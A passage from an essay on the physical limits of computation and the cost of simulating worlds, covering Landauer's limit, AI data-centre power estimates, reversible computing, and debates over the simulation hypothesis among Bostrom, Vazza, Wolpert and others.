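operations a second, or about 6 × 10³³ per joule. Dividing the energy among many processors doesn't raise the total, because each processor then has less energy and runs more slowly. The computer doesn't have to use this energy up, since it can in principle recover it after each operation.

### A one-kilogram computer

In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), Seth Lloyd of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology applied these ideas to an "ultimate laptop" with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. A kilogram has an energy of 9 × 10¹⁶ joules by Einstein's formula E = mc². With that energy, the Margolus–Levitin bound limits the laptop to at most 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second.

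To estimate storage, Lloyd imagined that all this energy had turned into light inside the litre and counted the states the light could be in, which gave about 2 × 10³¹ bits. This is far below the Bekenstein bound because it is based on what would actually fill the space. Adding other kinds of particle would raise the figure only slightly.

Both figures hold only for a computer that can use all its mass as energy, control it perfectly and isolate it from its surroundings. The memory would have a temperature of about 590 million degrees, and Lloyd compares it to a thermonuclear explosion. The computer would also have to shed its errors as heat through its small surface, so to avoid overheating it could make at most about one error in every 10¹⁰ operations. Even then it would give off 4 × 10²⁶ watts, about as much as the Sun.

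Lloyd's estimate for ordinary matter is more useful. A kilogram contains about 10²⁵ atomic nuclei, and experimental quantum computers already store bits on single nuclei. If every nucleus stored a bit and changed it 10¹⁵ times a second, the computer would perform about 10⁴⁰ operations a second. The ultimate laptop would store only about two million times as much. A laptop with a terabyte of storage holds about one bit for every trillion nuclei in a kilogram.

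A computer that held 10²³ bits and read them one after another at 10¹² bits a second would need more than 3,000 years to read them all once. Reading many parts of the memory at the same time would be much faster.

### Heat and today's data centres

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing information has a minimum cost. To erase a bit is to set it to 0 whatever it was before, so two different starting states lead to the same result. The basic laws of physics don't let two states of an isolated system merge, so the difference between them has to survive somewhere, usually in the random motion of nearby molecules. That motion is heat. For each erased bit, the computer must give off at least

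kT ln 2

joules, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature at which the heat finally leaves. At a room temperature of 300 kelvin, the Landauer limit is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Refrigerating the chips doesn't help if the heat still ends up in a warm room, because the refrigerator uses at least as much energy as the chips save. In deep space, at 2.7 kelvin, the limit is about 110 times lower.

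The research group Epoch AI estimates the power of data centres from satellite images, permits and other records. Colossus 2, in Memphis, was the largest operating AI data centre in September 2026, with computing equipment that could draw 946 megawatts. Dividing 946 million joules per second by the Landauer limit gives a maximum of 3.3 × 10²⁹ bits erased per second.

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranked an Amazon site used by Anthropic first in early November, at 1,037 megawatts. Colossus 2 has since regained first place with 1,246 megawatts, according to Epoch AI. That capacity raises Colossus 2's maximum to 4.3 × 10²⁹ bits a second. About 80% of these power estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

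Real chips do far less with this power. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 has the computing capacity of 1.475 million Nvidia H100 chips. Each H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ calculations a second on 16-bit numbers, so the site could produce about 2.4 × 10²² bits of results a second. If producing each bit required erasing only one bit, the laws of physics would allow about 18 million times as many bits of results for the same power.

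Part of this gap comes from the logic gates, the small circuits that combine bits. *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales* (Gurses, 2026) uses an industry figure of 6.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules each time a gate switches, about 230,000 times the Landauer limit. Published figures range from about 11,000 times the limit for a single transistor to a million times for a practical circuit with its wiring. The remaining factor of about 80 arises because a calculation takes many switches and because chips also use energy to store and move data.

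Engineers accept some of this waste to make chips reliable. Lloyd explains that an ordinary computer uses billions of electrons to represent one bit, so a few stray electrons don't matter. An industry roadmap that Gurses cites projects that the energy per switch will fall only by about half by 2033. By Epoch AI's count, the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is much faster than that improvement in efficiency. A digital mind could therefore gain a great deal from more hardware long before the Landauer limit constrained it.

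### Computing without erasing

The Landauer limit applies only to operations that lose information. The operation NOT, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, loses none, because the input can always be recovered from the output. The operation AND does lose information, because it gives 1 only if both of its inputs are 1, so an output of 0 leaves three possible pairs of inputs.

A reversible computer avoids this by keeping enough information to run each step backwards. The Toffoli gate, for example, takes three bits and flips the third if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts as 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two, which don't change. Passing the three bits through the gate again restores their original values. A computer can perform any calculation with gates of this kind.

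But intermediate results pile up, and erasing them would release the heat after all. In 1973 Charles Bennett found a solution. The computer finishes the calculation, copies the answer to a blank part of its memory, and then runs the calculation backwards until the memory that held the intermediate results is blank again. In principle, a computer that works slowly enough can do this while giving off almost no heat.

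Real devices are still some way from this ideal. Gurses describes superconducting circuits that use 1.4 × 10⁻²¹ joules per junction, the part that switches. This is about half the Landauer limit at room temperature, but the circuits run at 4.2 kelvin. Cooling them raises the total energy use to between about 35 and 35,000 times the room-temperature limit.

Even an ideal reversible computer would have to correct errors. Correction turns several possible states, one right and the others wrong, into a single right one, so it loses information. Reilly and Lloyd (2025), in *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers*, calculate the cost. If each step has a small probability ε of flipping a bit by mistake, it adds about

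ε log₂(1/ε)

bits of randomness. With one error in a million steps, that is about 0.00002 bits per step. A calculation of 10²⁰ steps would therefore produce about 2 × 10¹⁵ random bits. The computer would have to erase them at the usual price or keep them, in which case they would gradually fill its memory. Erasing them would still take 50,000 times less energy than erasing one bit at every step. But for a given error rate, the cost grows in proportion to the length of the calculation, so no computer can run forever on a fixed supply of energy and blank memory.

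Sandberg expects error correction to need fairly little energy, since higher energy barriers between 0 and 1 make accidental flips much rarer, and the computer doesn't have to lose the barrier's energy as heat. He adds that contact with the outside world also uses energy. A reversible computer can undo its own calculations but not outside events, such as a patient arriving at the hospital. Once the hospital mind's memory is full, it has to erase something whenever it records something new.

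### Size against speed

More hardware also takes up more space, and no signal can travel faster than light. To cover a distance d, a signal needs at least

t = d/c

seconds. Even if it could go straight through the planet, it would take about 43 milliseconds to cross the Earth's diameter and almost half a second to cross Jupiter's. A question sent to the far side of a Jupiter-sized mind would bring no answer for nearly a second. The mind could search every part of its memory at the same time, but no part of it could have all the results at once.

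How much signal delay matters depends on how fast the mind thinks. Sandberg divides the time a signal takes to cross a system by the time the system needs for one step. For the human brain, the ratio is about 1, because a nerve signal crosses ten centimetres in about a millisecond and a neuron takes about as long to act. The brain as a whole takes a tenth of a second or more to respond, and light travels 30,000 kilometres in a tenth of a second. Sandberg concludes that a humanlike mind running at normal speed could be about that large before delays slowed it down.

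A faster mind would have to be smaller. The size limit would be 30 kilometres at a thousand times human speed and 30 metres at a million times. The following table shows how long the delays would seem to a mind that thinks a thousand times faster than a person.

| Distance | Time for a signal to cross | How long it would seem |
|---|---|---|
| 30 kilometres | 0.1 milliseconds | 0.1 seconds |
| Earth's diameter | 43 milliseconds | 43 seconds |
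| Jupiter's diameter | 0.48 seconds | 8 minutes |
| Typical distance within a shell of computers around the Sun | 11 minutes | 7.6 days |

The last row is based on one of Sandberg's designs, which would use most of the solid matter in the solar system. A person who had to wait a week for each memory would probably rely on memories they could recall sooner.

Sandberg suggests organizing a large mind into levels, like those of the brain. Small parts would react quickly on their own, and slower, higher levels would coordinate them. The mind might still experience itself as a whole, since people do despite delays in their brains. But each small part would have to act without access to most of the mind's information.

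Heat also makes large computers harder to build. The volume of a ball grows with the cube of its radius but its surface only with the square, so a larger ball has less surface through which to cool each part. Sandberg's *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* considers a solid ball of processors that gives off 100 watts per cubic centimetre and cools only by radiating from its surface. The ball would melt if its radius were more than 29 centimetres. At the power density of a human brain, it could have a radius of two kilometres. Pipes and external radiators would allow larger sizes, but the pipes would take up space and lengthen signal delays. The post concludes that a planet-sized computer would have to use reversible computing or consist mostly of passive storage.

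In 1999, Sandberg sketched "Zeus", a planet-sized computer. It would be a ball of diamond-like material with a radius of 9,000 kilometres and 1.8 times the mass of the Earth. Its processors would form a surface layer only about 1,350 metres thick, because the connections between them would fill the interior. It could store up to 10⁴⁷ bits or perform up to 10⁴⁹ operations a second.

Sandberg's design keeps Zeus at 4 kelvin, so it can radiate only about 10¹⁰ watts into space. At that power, it can erase at most 2.6 × 10³² bits a second, or less than one bit for every 10¹⁶ operations. If Zeus filled its whole capacity with stored data, replacing that data once would take about 12 million years.

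### A computer as large as the universe

In *Computational capacity of the universe*, Lloyd estimated in three steps how much computing all the matter in the visible universe could have done since the Big Bang.

1. Light has had time t, the age of the universe, to reach us, so the visible universe has a volume of roughly (ct)³. If its average density is ρ, its matter has an energy of about ρc² × (ct)³.
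2. By the Margolus–Levitin bound, dividing this energy by ħ gives the approximate number of operations a second.
3. Multiplying by t gives the total, ρc⁵t⁴/ħ.

For a universe with a density of 10⁻²⁷ kilograms per cubic metre and an age of ten billion years, the total is about 10¹²⁰ operations. The calculation ignores small numerical factors and the universe's continuing expansion, so the result is only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

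To estimate storage, Lloyd assumed that all the matter had turned into radiation and that every property of every particle held information. This gives about 10⁹⁰ bits. If gravity can store information too, the total might be 10¹²⁰ bits, but physicists can't be sure without a quantum theory of gravity.

Some searches a mind might want to make would take far more steps than these limits allow. A computer made of the whole universe could not have checked all 10²³² groups of forty patients, or even all 2⁴⁰⁰ combinations of 400 yes-or-no choices, since 10¹²⁰ is about 2³⁹⁹. *Universal Limits on Computation* (2004) finds that waiting longer wouldn't remove the limit if the universe's expansion keeps accelerating, because the amount of computing any observer can ever do would also be finite, and of a similar size.

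If the universe can hold only a finite amount of information, no memory inside it could be guaranteed to record the universe's complete state. Suppose it takes N bits to specify the state of the universe and the memory has M bits. The universe then has 2ᴺ possible states and the memory has 2ᴹ. If M is smaller than N, some different states of the universe must produce the same record, and a mind reading that record couldn't tell which state the universe was in. If M equals N, the memory is the entire universe, so nothing is left to read it.

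The argument would fail if storage were infinite, because an infinite collection can be paired one-to-one with a part of itself. For example, every whole number can be paired with its double, even though the doubles leave out all the odd numbers. The finite limit therefore matters, even though 10⁹⁰ bits is far more than anyone could use.

If the universe began in a simple state and follows simple laws, a short program might be enough to generate its whole history, and could serve as a compressed record of it. But the mind would have to run the program to learn any particular fact, such as whether a certain woman has a tumour. Lloyd points out that his figures are also a minimum for a quantum computer that directly simulates the universe, so the simulation wouldn't fit inside the universe.

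A mind needs much less storage if it leaves out most of the detail. Storing a terabyte about each of eight billion people would take about 6 × 10²² bits. At one bit per atomic nucleus, those records would fit in less than ten grams of ordinary matter.

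## What would it cost to simulate a rich world?

A few grams of matter could hold a terabyte of records on each living person, but records only describe what has already happened. To predict what those people would do next, a digital mind would have to simulate them and their surroundings from moment to moment. Researchers disagree about how much of the world a computer would have to calculate, so their estimates of the computation needed for each simulated second differ by a factor of more than 10⁵⁵.

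### Counting only the minds

Bostrom (2003), in *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?*, estimated how much computation it would take to run an ancestor simulation, which models past people in enough detail for them to have experiences. He assumed that a computer running the right program would be conscious, and that copying a brain down to its synapses, the junctions between neurons, would be detailed enough.

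There are several ways to estimate how much computation it would take to simulate one brain. Engineers have reproduced in software how the retina sharpens contrast, and scaling up that software's computation to the whole brain gives about 10¹⁴ operations a second. An estimate based on the number of synapses and how often they fire gives 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷. Bostrom multiplies these per-brain figures to estimate the total for a simulation containing many brains.

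1. He assumes 100 billion people who live for 50 years each, with about 30 million seconds in a year. That makes 1.5 × 10²⁰ seconds of human life.
2. At 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ operations a second, simulating all those lives takes 1.5 × 10³⁴ to 1.5 × 10³⁷ operations.

Bostrom's published range of 10³³ to 10³⁶ operations is too low by a factor of 15, but this hardly affects his conclusion. He cites a rough estimate that a computer with the mass of a large planet could perform 10⁴² operations a second, and infers that it could simulate the whole mental history of humankind by using less than a millionth of its power for one second. With the corrected figures, it might need 15 millionths.

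Heat makes more difference, because erasing bits produces it. It limits Zeus, Sandberg's design for a planet-sized computer, to erasing at most 2.6 × 10³² bits a second. If every operation erased one bit, Zeus would take between a minute and 16 hours to simulate human history. Based on Epoch AI's estimate of its capacity, Colossus 2 performs about 1.5 × 10²¹ calculations a second. If one of its calculations counts as one of Bostrom's operations, it would need between 320,000 years and 320 million years for the same simulation. It might still have enough computing power to run between 15,000 and 15 million human minds at normal speed.

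Bostrom thinks simulating the surroundings would add little to the computation needed to simulate the brains. A person's senses take in at most about 10⁸ bits a second, very little compared with the activity of the brain. The simulation could leave out the inside of the Earth and represent distant stars very crudely. Since the computer would track everyone's beliefs and intentions, it would detect when somebody was about to use a microscope and could fill in the details just in time. If an error occurred, the computer could go back a few seconds and rerun the simulation.

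Bostrom makes an exception for machines that rely on microscopic processes and give results people can check, especially computers. A simulation might have to represent these continuously, down to their individual logic elements. In 2003 he thought this would take little computation, but noted that it might eventually take more than simulating the brains. Lloyd and Reilly (2025), in *Natural Intelligence*, estimate that the world's computers perform 10²⁰ to 10²² operations a second. On Bostrom's estimates, simulating eight billion brains would take 8 × 10²³ to 8 × 10²⁶ operations a second. If simulating each computer operation took a thousand steps, the computers could already require more computation than the brains on his lowest estimate, though not on his highest.

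### Counting physical detail

In *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe* (2025), the astrophysicist Franco Vazza instead starts from physics and calculates the resources a simulation would require as follows.

1. He uses the Bekenstein bound as the number of bits in the region.
2. Multiplying this by the Landauer limit gives the least energy needed to write all those bits once. Vazza generously assumes that the computer works at 2.7 kelvin, the temperature of deep space.
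3. The computer has to update the bits at every time step, so the length of a step determines how fast the simulation can run.

| Simulation | Bits | Energy to write them once | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible universe, in full | 3.5 × 10¹²⁴ | 9 × 10¹⁰¹ joules | 3 × 10³⁰ times the energy in the visible universe |
| Earth, in full | 9.8 × 10⁷⁴ | 2.5 × 10⁵² joules | The whole mass of 140,000 Suns, turned into energy |
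| Earth, at low resolution | 1.65 × 10⁵¹ | 4.3 × 10²⁸ joules | Everything the Sun gives off in two minutes |

"In full" means down to the Planck length, about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ metres, where physicists expect their current theories to fail. Simulating the universe at that scale is clearly impossible. Simulating the Earth is hardly more feasible, because Vazza expects the computer to use about as much energy again at every step. Converting the entire Milky Way into energy would power only about ten million steps, each lasting a tiny fraction of a second.

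The low-resolution case is more interesting because an advanced civilisation might well be able to collect that much energy. Vazza looked for the coarsest grain consistent with what physicists have observed. Neutrinos are particles that can pass through the Earth, and detectors have recorded some with energies of about 10¹⁷ electronvolts. In quantum physics, a particle's energy corresponds to a wavelength, which at this energy is about 1.2 × 10⁻²³ metres. Vazza argues that a simulation with a coarser grain could not reproduce these neutrinos. He admits that it isn't obvious how to convert a grain size into a number of bits. He divides the figure for the full Earth by the square of the ratio between the neutrino wavelength and the Planck length.

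The low-resolution simulation fails on speed. Light crosses one grain in 4.1 × 10⁻³² seconds, so each simulated second takes about 2.4 × 10³¹ steps. Vazza gives the job to the fastest computer physics seems to allow, a microscopic black hole, which could change each of its bits between 8 × 10¹⁵ and 5.6 × 10¹⁷ times a second. One second on the simulated Earth would then take between 1.3 million and 95 million years. (Vazza prints 14 million years for the lower figure, but his own number of seconds comes to 1.3 million.)

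He also considers much longer steps of 10⁻²⁰ seconds, roughly the shortest time anyone has measured directly. At the same speeds, simulating one second would take between three minutes and three and a half hours, but would require power comparable to that of a quasar, one of the brightest objects in the universe.

### Does a simulation need all this?

Vazza's bit counts are the most information that a region could hold, and the Earth holds far less. It contains about 10⁵⁰ atoms, and 180 bits per atom would be enough to list each one's element and its position to within about its own width. The whole list would take about 2 × 10⁵² bits. Vazza's figure for the full Earth is 5 × 10²² times larger, because the Bekenstein bound also allows for states in which the Earth would be nothing like a planet.

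The low-resolution figure happens to be about 16 bits per atom, so Vazza's least demanding simulation has nearly enough memory to track every atom in the planet, including those in the core that nobody will ever examine.

Vazza acknowledges that a description could be much shorter than the maximum. In earlier work, he found that about 4 × 10¹⁶ bits were enough to describe statistically how the largest structures in the universe evolve. But he thinks an error-free simulation at all scales would need far more, and doubts that anyone could cut his figures by several orders of magnitude. That doubt seems wrong for the full Earth, unless the simulation has to reproduce unknown events at the Planck length.

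He also assumes the computer updates every part of the Earth at every step, at the rate that the most energetic neutrinos require. Those neutrinos are rare and detectors pick up very few of them, so a simulation could calculate those few in detail and treat the rest much more crudely. His energy estimate is also too high if the computer is reversible, since it would have to erase only a small share of its bits.

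In *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, Bostrom (2025) replies that critics like Vazza miss the point, because nobody proposed simulating everything. Many computer games create a landscape only when a player reaches it, so the game world can be far larger than what the computer stores.

Edge and Brown (2026) made the same objection in a commentary in *Frontiers in Physics*, which had published Vazza's paper, and explained it further in an online article, *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*. They accept that Vazza's calculations are probably right, but say they apply to simulating physics, while Bostrom was writing about simulating experience. A video game can stop a car at a wall without calculating the wall's molecules. Vazza had briefly considered simulating only minds, and argued that many people can share a consistent world only if there is a detailed model of it, which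 soon needs too much computing power once people do physics experiments. Edge and Brown call this an assertion, arguing that experimenters need consistent results only where they are looking.

In a Mastodon post, Vazza (2026) stood by his paper and joked that the two sides could keep telling each other "you miss the point" forever. He said he had tested the versions of the hypothesis that physics can test.

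Edge and Brown seem right that Vazza hasn't shown why simulating a shared world must take so many resources, but they don't calculate how many it would take either. They mention an estimate that people process only about 10 bits a second. That figure measures how much information people use when they act, so it is a poor guide to how much computing it takes to produce an experience.

Bostrom and his defenders add that a simulator might live in a universe with different physics and much better computers. This may support the hypothesis that we are simulated, but a digital mind that people build here would still be limited by the physics of our universe.

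### Convincing worlds and accurate ones

Bostrom's method can produce a world that convinces the people in it. A digital mind needs another method to learn about the real world, because it learns nothing from details it has made up. If the hospital mind fills in a simulated patient's tumour when a simulated surgeon looks for one, it learns nothing about whether the real patient has a tumour.

Bostrom's estimate includes the computation needed to run 100 billion brains, but not the work of finding out what was in them. Nobody recorded the brain of a medieval farmer, and many different brains would fit the few facts that survive about him. An ancestor simulation could therefore show only what a farmer like him might have thought.

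What a mind must simulate also depends on the question it is trying to answer. To test a new drug, the hospital mind would need to simulate the chemistry of livers and kidneys as well as brains. Lloyd and Reilly's paper helps to estimate how much computation this would take. They divided the energy that life uses by the energy of a typical chemical event, such as making or breaking a bond, to estimate how many of these events keep living things going. All life on Earth comes to 10³³ to 10³⁵ events a second, and one human body to 10²⁰ to 10²².

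If each event took only one operation, simulating one body would take between a thousand and a hundred million times as much computation as simulating a mind by Bostrom's method. Simulating one second of all life on Earth would take about as much as his ancestor simulation of all of human history. The real amount would be higher, because working out how even a small molecule will react takes many operations.

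The next table compares these levels of detail. The figures for Vazza's simulations are based on an assumed one operation per bit at each step. For the full Earth, a step is the time light takes to cross a Planck length.

| What the computer simulates | Operations per simulated second | Time needed at 10⁴² operations a second |
|---|---|---|
| Eight billion brains | 8 × 10²³ to 8 × 10²⁶ | Less than 10⁻¹⁵ seconds |
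| The chemistry of all life | 10³³ to 10³⁵ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁷ seconds |
| Vazza's low-resolution Earth | 4 × 10⁸² | 10³³ years |
| Vazza's full Earth | 2 × 10¹¹⁸ | 6 × 10⁶⁸ years |

The last figure is about a fiftieth of the operations the visible universe could have performed since the Big Bang, by Lloyd's estimate. A planet-sized computer could easily simulate a world of minds, and probably one with a good deal of biology, but it couldn't track everything that happens on one planet.

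### Details that leave traces

A simulation can leave out detail most easily when nobody will check. The philosopher David Chalmers's *Online Appendices for Reality+* gives the example of a bowl of ice that melts while nobody is there. A simple model that gives the temperature of the water a day later may be enough. If someone watches the ice melt, the simulation needs more detail, and if a camera records it for scientists to study, it needs far more. Chalmers suspects that most things leave similar traces. A simplified hurricane would affect its surroundings slightly differently from a real one, and a careful enough investigator might notice.

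Suppose a simulated hospital freezes a piece of a patient's tumour, and thirty years later someone reads its DNA. The computer needn't store the DNA in the meantime, but the sequence it eventually generates has to be consistent with the patient's parents and children, her old blood tests and which drugs helped her. The more the inhabitants record, the harder it gets to generate a sequence that fits. In the worst case, this would be like completing an enormous sudoku, and nobody knows an efficient way to do that.

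### Quantum systems

Some physical processes take a lot of computation to simulate even on a small scale. An exact description of n quantum particles with two states each generally takes 2ⁿ numbers, so 300 particles already need about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Physicists often avoid storing all these numbers by using quantum Monte Carlo, which samples configurations at random and averages their contributions. In some systems, large positive and negative contributions almost cancel out, so the average is tiny compared with the random errors. The number of samples needed can then grow exponentially with the size of the system.

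In 2017 the physicists Zohar Ringel and Dmitry Kovrizhin argued that the method has an obstacle of this kind in certain systems related to the quantum Hall effect, in which a magnetic field makes the electrical resistance of a thin material change in exact steps. Some news reports took this as proof that we don't live in a simulation, but Bostrom points out that the simulators could use quantum computers. That seems a good answer because, according to Lloyd and Reilly, a quantum computer could in principle efficiently simulate any quantum system of limited size and energy.

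Bostrom also suggests that a simulation could produce only readings that look right. This works unless the inhabitants can tell a correct reading from a plausible one. Suppose they build a large quantum computer and use it to find the prime factors of a huge number. They can check the answer by multiplying the factors, so the simulation has to supply the right ones. If it runs on an ordinary computer, it would have to factor the number itself, which no one has publicly shown such a computer can do in a reasonable time. It could avoid this only by interfering with the experiment or with the people who check it.

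### Processes with no shortcut

Astronomers can work out where Jupiter will be in a thousand years without calculating its position on every day until then. The physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram argues that many processes have no such shortcut. He calls a process computationally irreducible if its result can't be found with substantially less work than going through every step.

His best-known example, Rule 30, is a row of cells that are each either 0 or 1. To get the next row, look at each cell and its two neighbours. The new value is 1 if exactly one of the following is true: the left neighbour is 1, or at least one of the other two cells is 1. Starting from a single 1, the first four rows are

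1
111
11001
1101111

and the middle column reads 1, 1, 0, 1. Further down, this column looks random, although nothing about it is left to chance. Wolfram conjectured that finding its millionth entry takes about as much work as running a million steps.

A mind can know the rule and the starting row exactly, so it doesn't face the difficulty that chaos causes for weather forecasters. It still has to compute every step, though. A faster computer will get to the answer sooner, but intelligence doesn't help the mind skip steps.

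Filling in details on demand saves much less work when a process is irreducible. If somebody looks inside a box where such a process has been running for a year, the computer has to simulate the whole year before it can show the correct contents. It avoids that work only if nobody ever looks, or if nobody could tell that the contents were wrong. Matching the statistics may still take little computation. About half the entries in Rule 30's middle column seem to be 1s, and for many purposes a simulation could use random digits instead.

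### How finely must a computer model a brain?

Bostrom's estimate of 10¹⁷ operations a second might be too low if thoughts depend on what happens inside synapses. He allows for this possibility, but expects brains to have a lot of redundancy to compensate for their unreliable parts. Lloyd and Reilly estimate that about 10¹⁹ molecules a second carry signals across the brain's synapses. If simulating each molecule took one operation, simulating human history would take 1.5 × 10³⁹ operations. The planet-sized computer would still need only about two thousandths of a second, and Zeus would need about two months.

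Chaos would be a more serious problem for accuracy if it affects the whole brain. Suppose small errors in a simulated brain doubled every tenth of a second. A copy accurate to one part in a million would go completely wrong after about two seconds, and one accurate to one part in a trillion would last only two seconds longer.

A simulation goes wrong in this sense when the copy no longer does what the original does. The copy might still think and talk like the same person, just as you would still be yourself if you had said something slightly different this morning. A simulation of typical people may therefore need no more detail than Bostrom assumes. If the hospital mind ran a copy of a particular patient to predict her decision, finer modelling might add very little, and it would require equally fine measurements of her brain.

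### Learned world models

A simulation can also use a world model, a program that learns from recordings what usually happens next, without calculating the physics behind it. Bostrom expects simulators to use generative AI in this way to turn a crude description of someone's surroundings into plausible sights and sounds.

In August 2025 Google DeepMind announced Genie 3, a model that turns a written description into a scene a user can walk around in. It produced 24 frames a second at a resolution of 1,280 by 720 pixels, or about 530 million bits a second before compression. That is about five times Bostrom's estimate of what human senses can take in. But its worlds remained consistent for only a few minutes, and its memory of things out of view lasted about one minute. These figures are more than a year old, and later models may well do better.

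If you walk away from a tree in an ordinary game and come back, the tree will still be there because the game engine has stored its position. A world model has to generate the tree again from its memory of what came before. The difficulty is in finding and using the right part of that memory, and language models have the same difficulty with long texts. Storage isn't the obstacle, since a whole day of such video would take up less than six terabytes even without compression. One solution would be to keep an exact list of objects and let the model generate only how they look.

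AI weather models are also a kind of world model. They need far less computing than traditional models, but they can miss some of the physics. Pangu-Weather, for example, failed to capture how tiny errors grow. People often run simulations to find out what would happen if conditions were different, but a learned simulation that is reliable for situations like those in its training data can still get this wrong.

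### Do undecidable questions rule out a simulation?

Some physicists think no amount of computing would be enough. *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything* (Faizal, Krauss and colleagues, 2025) argues roughly as follows.

1. A final theory of physics would be a set of axioms that a program could list. It would be consistent and would include arithmetic.
2. By Gödel's first theorem, some true statements in the language of this theory can't be proved from its axioms.
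3. Some of these statements describe physical facts, such as the exact microscopic state of a black hole.
4. The universe must therefore contain something that settles these facts and isn't an algorithm.
5. Every simulation is an algorithm, so none could reproduce the universe.

Faizal and colleagues support this with known results about undecidable questions in physics. For example, no program can determine, for every idealised, infinitely large material, whether exciting it takes some minimum amount of energy. They conclude that it is logically impossible for our universe to be a simulation.

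Redden (2025) replies in *Provability vs. Execution* that they confuse what a system can prove with what it can do. His example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. No program can determine for every starting pattern whether it will ever settle down. Yet any computer can work out a finite pattern step by step without answering this question.

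The reply seems decisive. If the argument worked, it would also show that no computer could simulate another, because some truths about what computers will do can't be proved from any such set of axioms either. But computers simulate each other all the time. To rule out a simulation, Faizal and colleagues would need to find a physical process whose next step depends on the answer to a question that no program can answer. Redden points out that nobody has found one.

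They rely partly on Lucas and Penrose's argument about human mathematicians, which has the weaknesses Aaronson described. In *On whether we're living in a simulation*, Aaronson also rejects the idea of Penrose and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff that uncomputable physics causes consciousness. He thinks physics as we know it suggests the universe is, in some sense, a giant computer program.

### A universe that simulates itself

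Wolpert (2024), in *Implications of computer science theory for the simulation hypothesis*, proved that a computer could simulate its whole universe, even though it would have to simulate itself, including its simulation of itself, and so on without end. The proof requires that the universe's laws be computable and that the universe contain a computer that can run any program and whose memory can grow without limit.

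The proof relies on a theorem that the logician Stephen Kleene published in 1938. The theorem implies that a program can use its own text as data without containing a complete copy of it. Suppose the computer has to find the state of the universe after a time t.

1. Let g be the function that gives this state. It depends on how everything outside the computer starts out, w, and on the program the computer starts with, n. Because the laws are computable, some program can calculate g(w, n).
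2. By Kleene's theorem, there is a program n* that reads w and then calculates g(w, n*). This is the state after time t of a universe whose computer started with n* itself.
3. The computer can run any program, so someone can load n* into it. It will eventually finish and print the state of the whole universe at time t, including its own state at that time.

In one of Wolpert's examples, the computer records the state of its surroundings and then only counts until time t, which makes its own state at t easy to work out. After t, it calculates what happened to everything else from the recorded state. Wolpert regards this as a mild form of cheating, but he also describes a computer that keeps calculating throughout and produces one past state of the universe after another.

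A computer that simulates its own universe cannot finish computing the universe's state at time t until after t. If it had finished by then, its memory at time t would contain a description of everything inside and outside the memory. The memory's contents would have to be longer than they are, which is impossible for a finite memory. Because the answer always arrives late, self-simulation is consistent with Wolpert's earlier proof that no device can correctly predict everything about a universe it belongs to.

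Wolpert doesn't claim that our universe meets his assumptions. If our universe can hold only a finite amount of information, as Lloyd's estimates suggest, no memory in it can grow without limit. Even in a universe that met his assumptions, the hospital mind could find out everything that happened on Monday only after Monday was over, and only if it had known the complete state of the world outside its computer when Monday began.

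## What could a digital mind control, in a simulated world and outside it?

A mind that simulates a separate, smaller world is better placed to know and control that world than one that simulates its own. It can pause the simulated world, read its whole state and change anything in it. Bostrom writes that people who ran an ancestor simulation would be "omnipotent" because they could break its physical laws, and "omniscient" because they could monitor everything that happened in it. He puts both words in quotation marks and calls the comparison with gods loose.

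David Chalmers takes a similar view in his book *Reality+* (2022). In Nautilus' *The Simulated World According to David Chalmers*, he says that if our universe is a simulation, its creator might know everything about it and have complete power over it. But he sees no reason to expect this creator to be especially good or wise, and says it "might just be a teenage hacker in the next universe up". In a passage quoted in the blog post *An Australian philosopher's fascinating argument against God*, Chalmers adds that even a perfectly good simulator wouldn't be a god, because a god must be worthy of worship and he thinks no being is. The post objects, fairly, that he offers no argument for this.

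In *How to Be a God*, the game designer Richard Bartle (2022) defines a god as someone who controls the physics of a reality, whether or not they are good or worshipped. He concludes that he is literally a god of MUD, an online text world that Roy Trubshaw began at the University of Essex in 1978 and that Bartle soon joined him in developing. By physics he means rules that enforce themselves. A character in MUD can't break the program's rules the way a driver in Britain can break the law by driving on the right. MUD also gave some players extra powers as wizards and witches. In *Gods and games*, Bartle (2011) doesn't count them as gods, because their powers were part of the program and only he and Trubshaw could rewrite it.

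By this definition, nobody can be a god of their own world. Bartle argues that if people could change the laws of physics, that ability would itself be one of the laws. A simulator can create a stone that no simulated person can lift and then move it by changing a few numbers, but this doesn't help it lift a stone in the room where its computer stands. Wolpert's limits on control also apply to it outside the simulation.

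Simulators may themselves be simulated. Bostrom points out that their own simulators could punish them, so only those at the unsimulated bottom level would answer to nobody. Since no one could be sure of being at the bottom, everyone would have some reason to behave well. Drob (2023), in *Are you praying to a videogame God?*, argues that a simulator would be a finite being with no better claim to worship than a powerful earthly monarch. Even an afterlife it provided would end if the base computer stopped working.

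### Reading every bit

Companies that run online games can read every variable in them, but they still struggle to find bots, programs that pose as players. Many bots collect goods in the game for their owners to sell for real money. In his 2022 book, Bartle imagines a company that bans ten thousand bots and misses ten thousand more. The game's memory records everything a character does, but not whether a person or a program controls it from outside.

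How much a simulator can read from its inhabitants' minds depends on whether their brains are part of the simulation. Chalmers calls someone a "bio-sim" if they have a biological brain outside the simulation, like Neo in the film *The Matrix*, and a "pure sim" if their brain is part of the program. A digital mind that ran a virtual world for human visitors would see only what they did there. With pure sims, it could also read the state of every simulated neuron.

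It would then have to work out what the neurons represented. A list of the connections in a brain doesn't show which of them encode a plan to use the microscope. Simulators who tracked everyone's beliefs, as Bostrom expects, would need a theory of how brains encode beliefs as well as enough computing power. They could develop this theory through experiments that no neuroscientist can do, such as making a thousand copies of a person, changing a different group of neurons in each and asking them all the same question. If the copies were conscious, the simulators would be experimenting on a thousand people.

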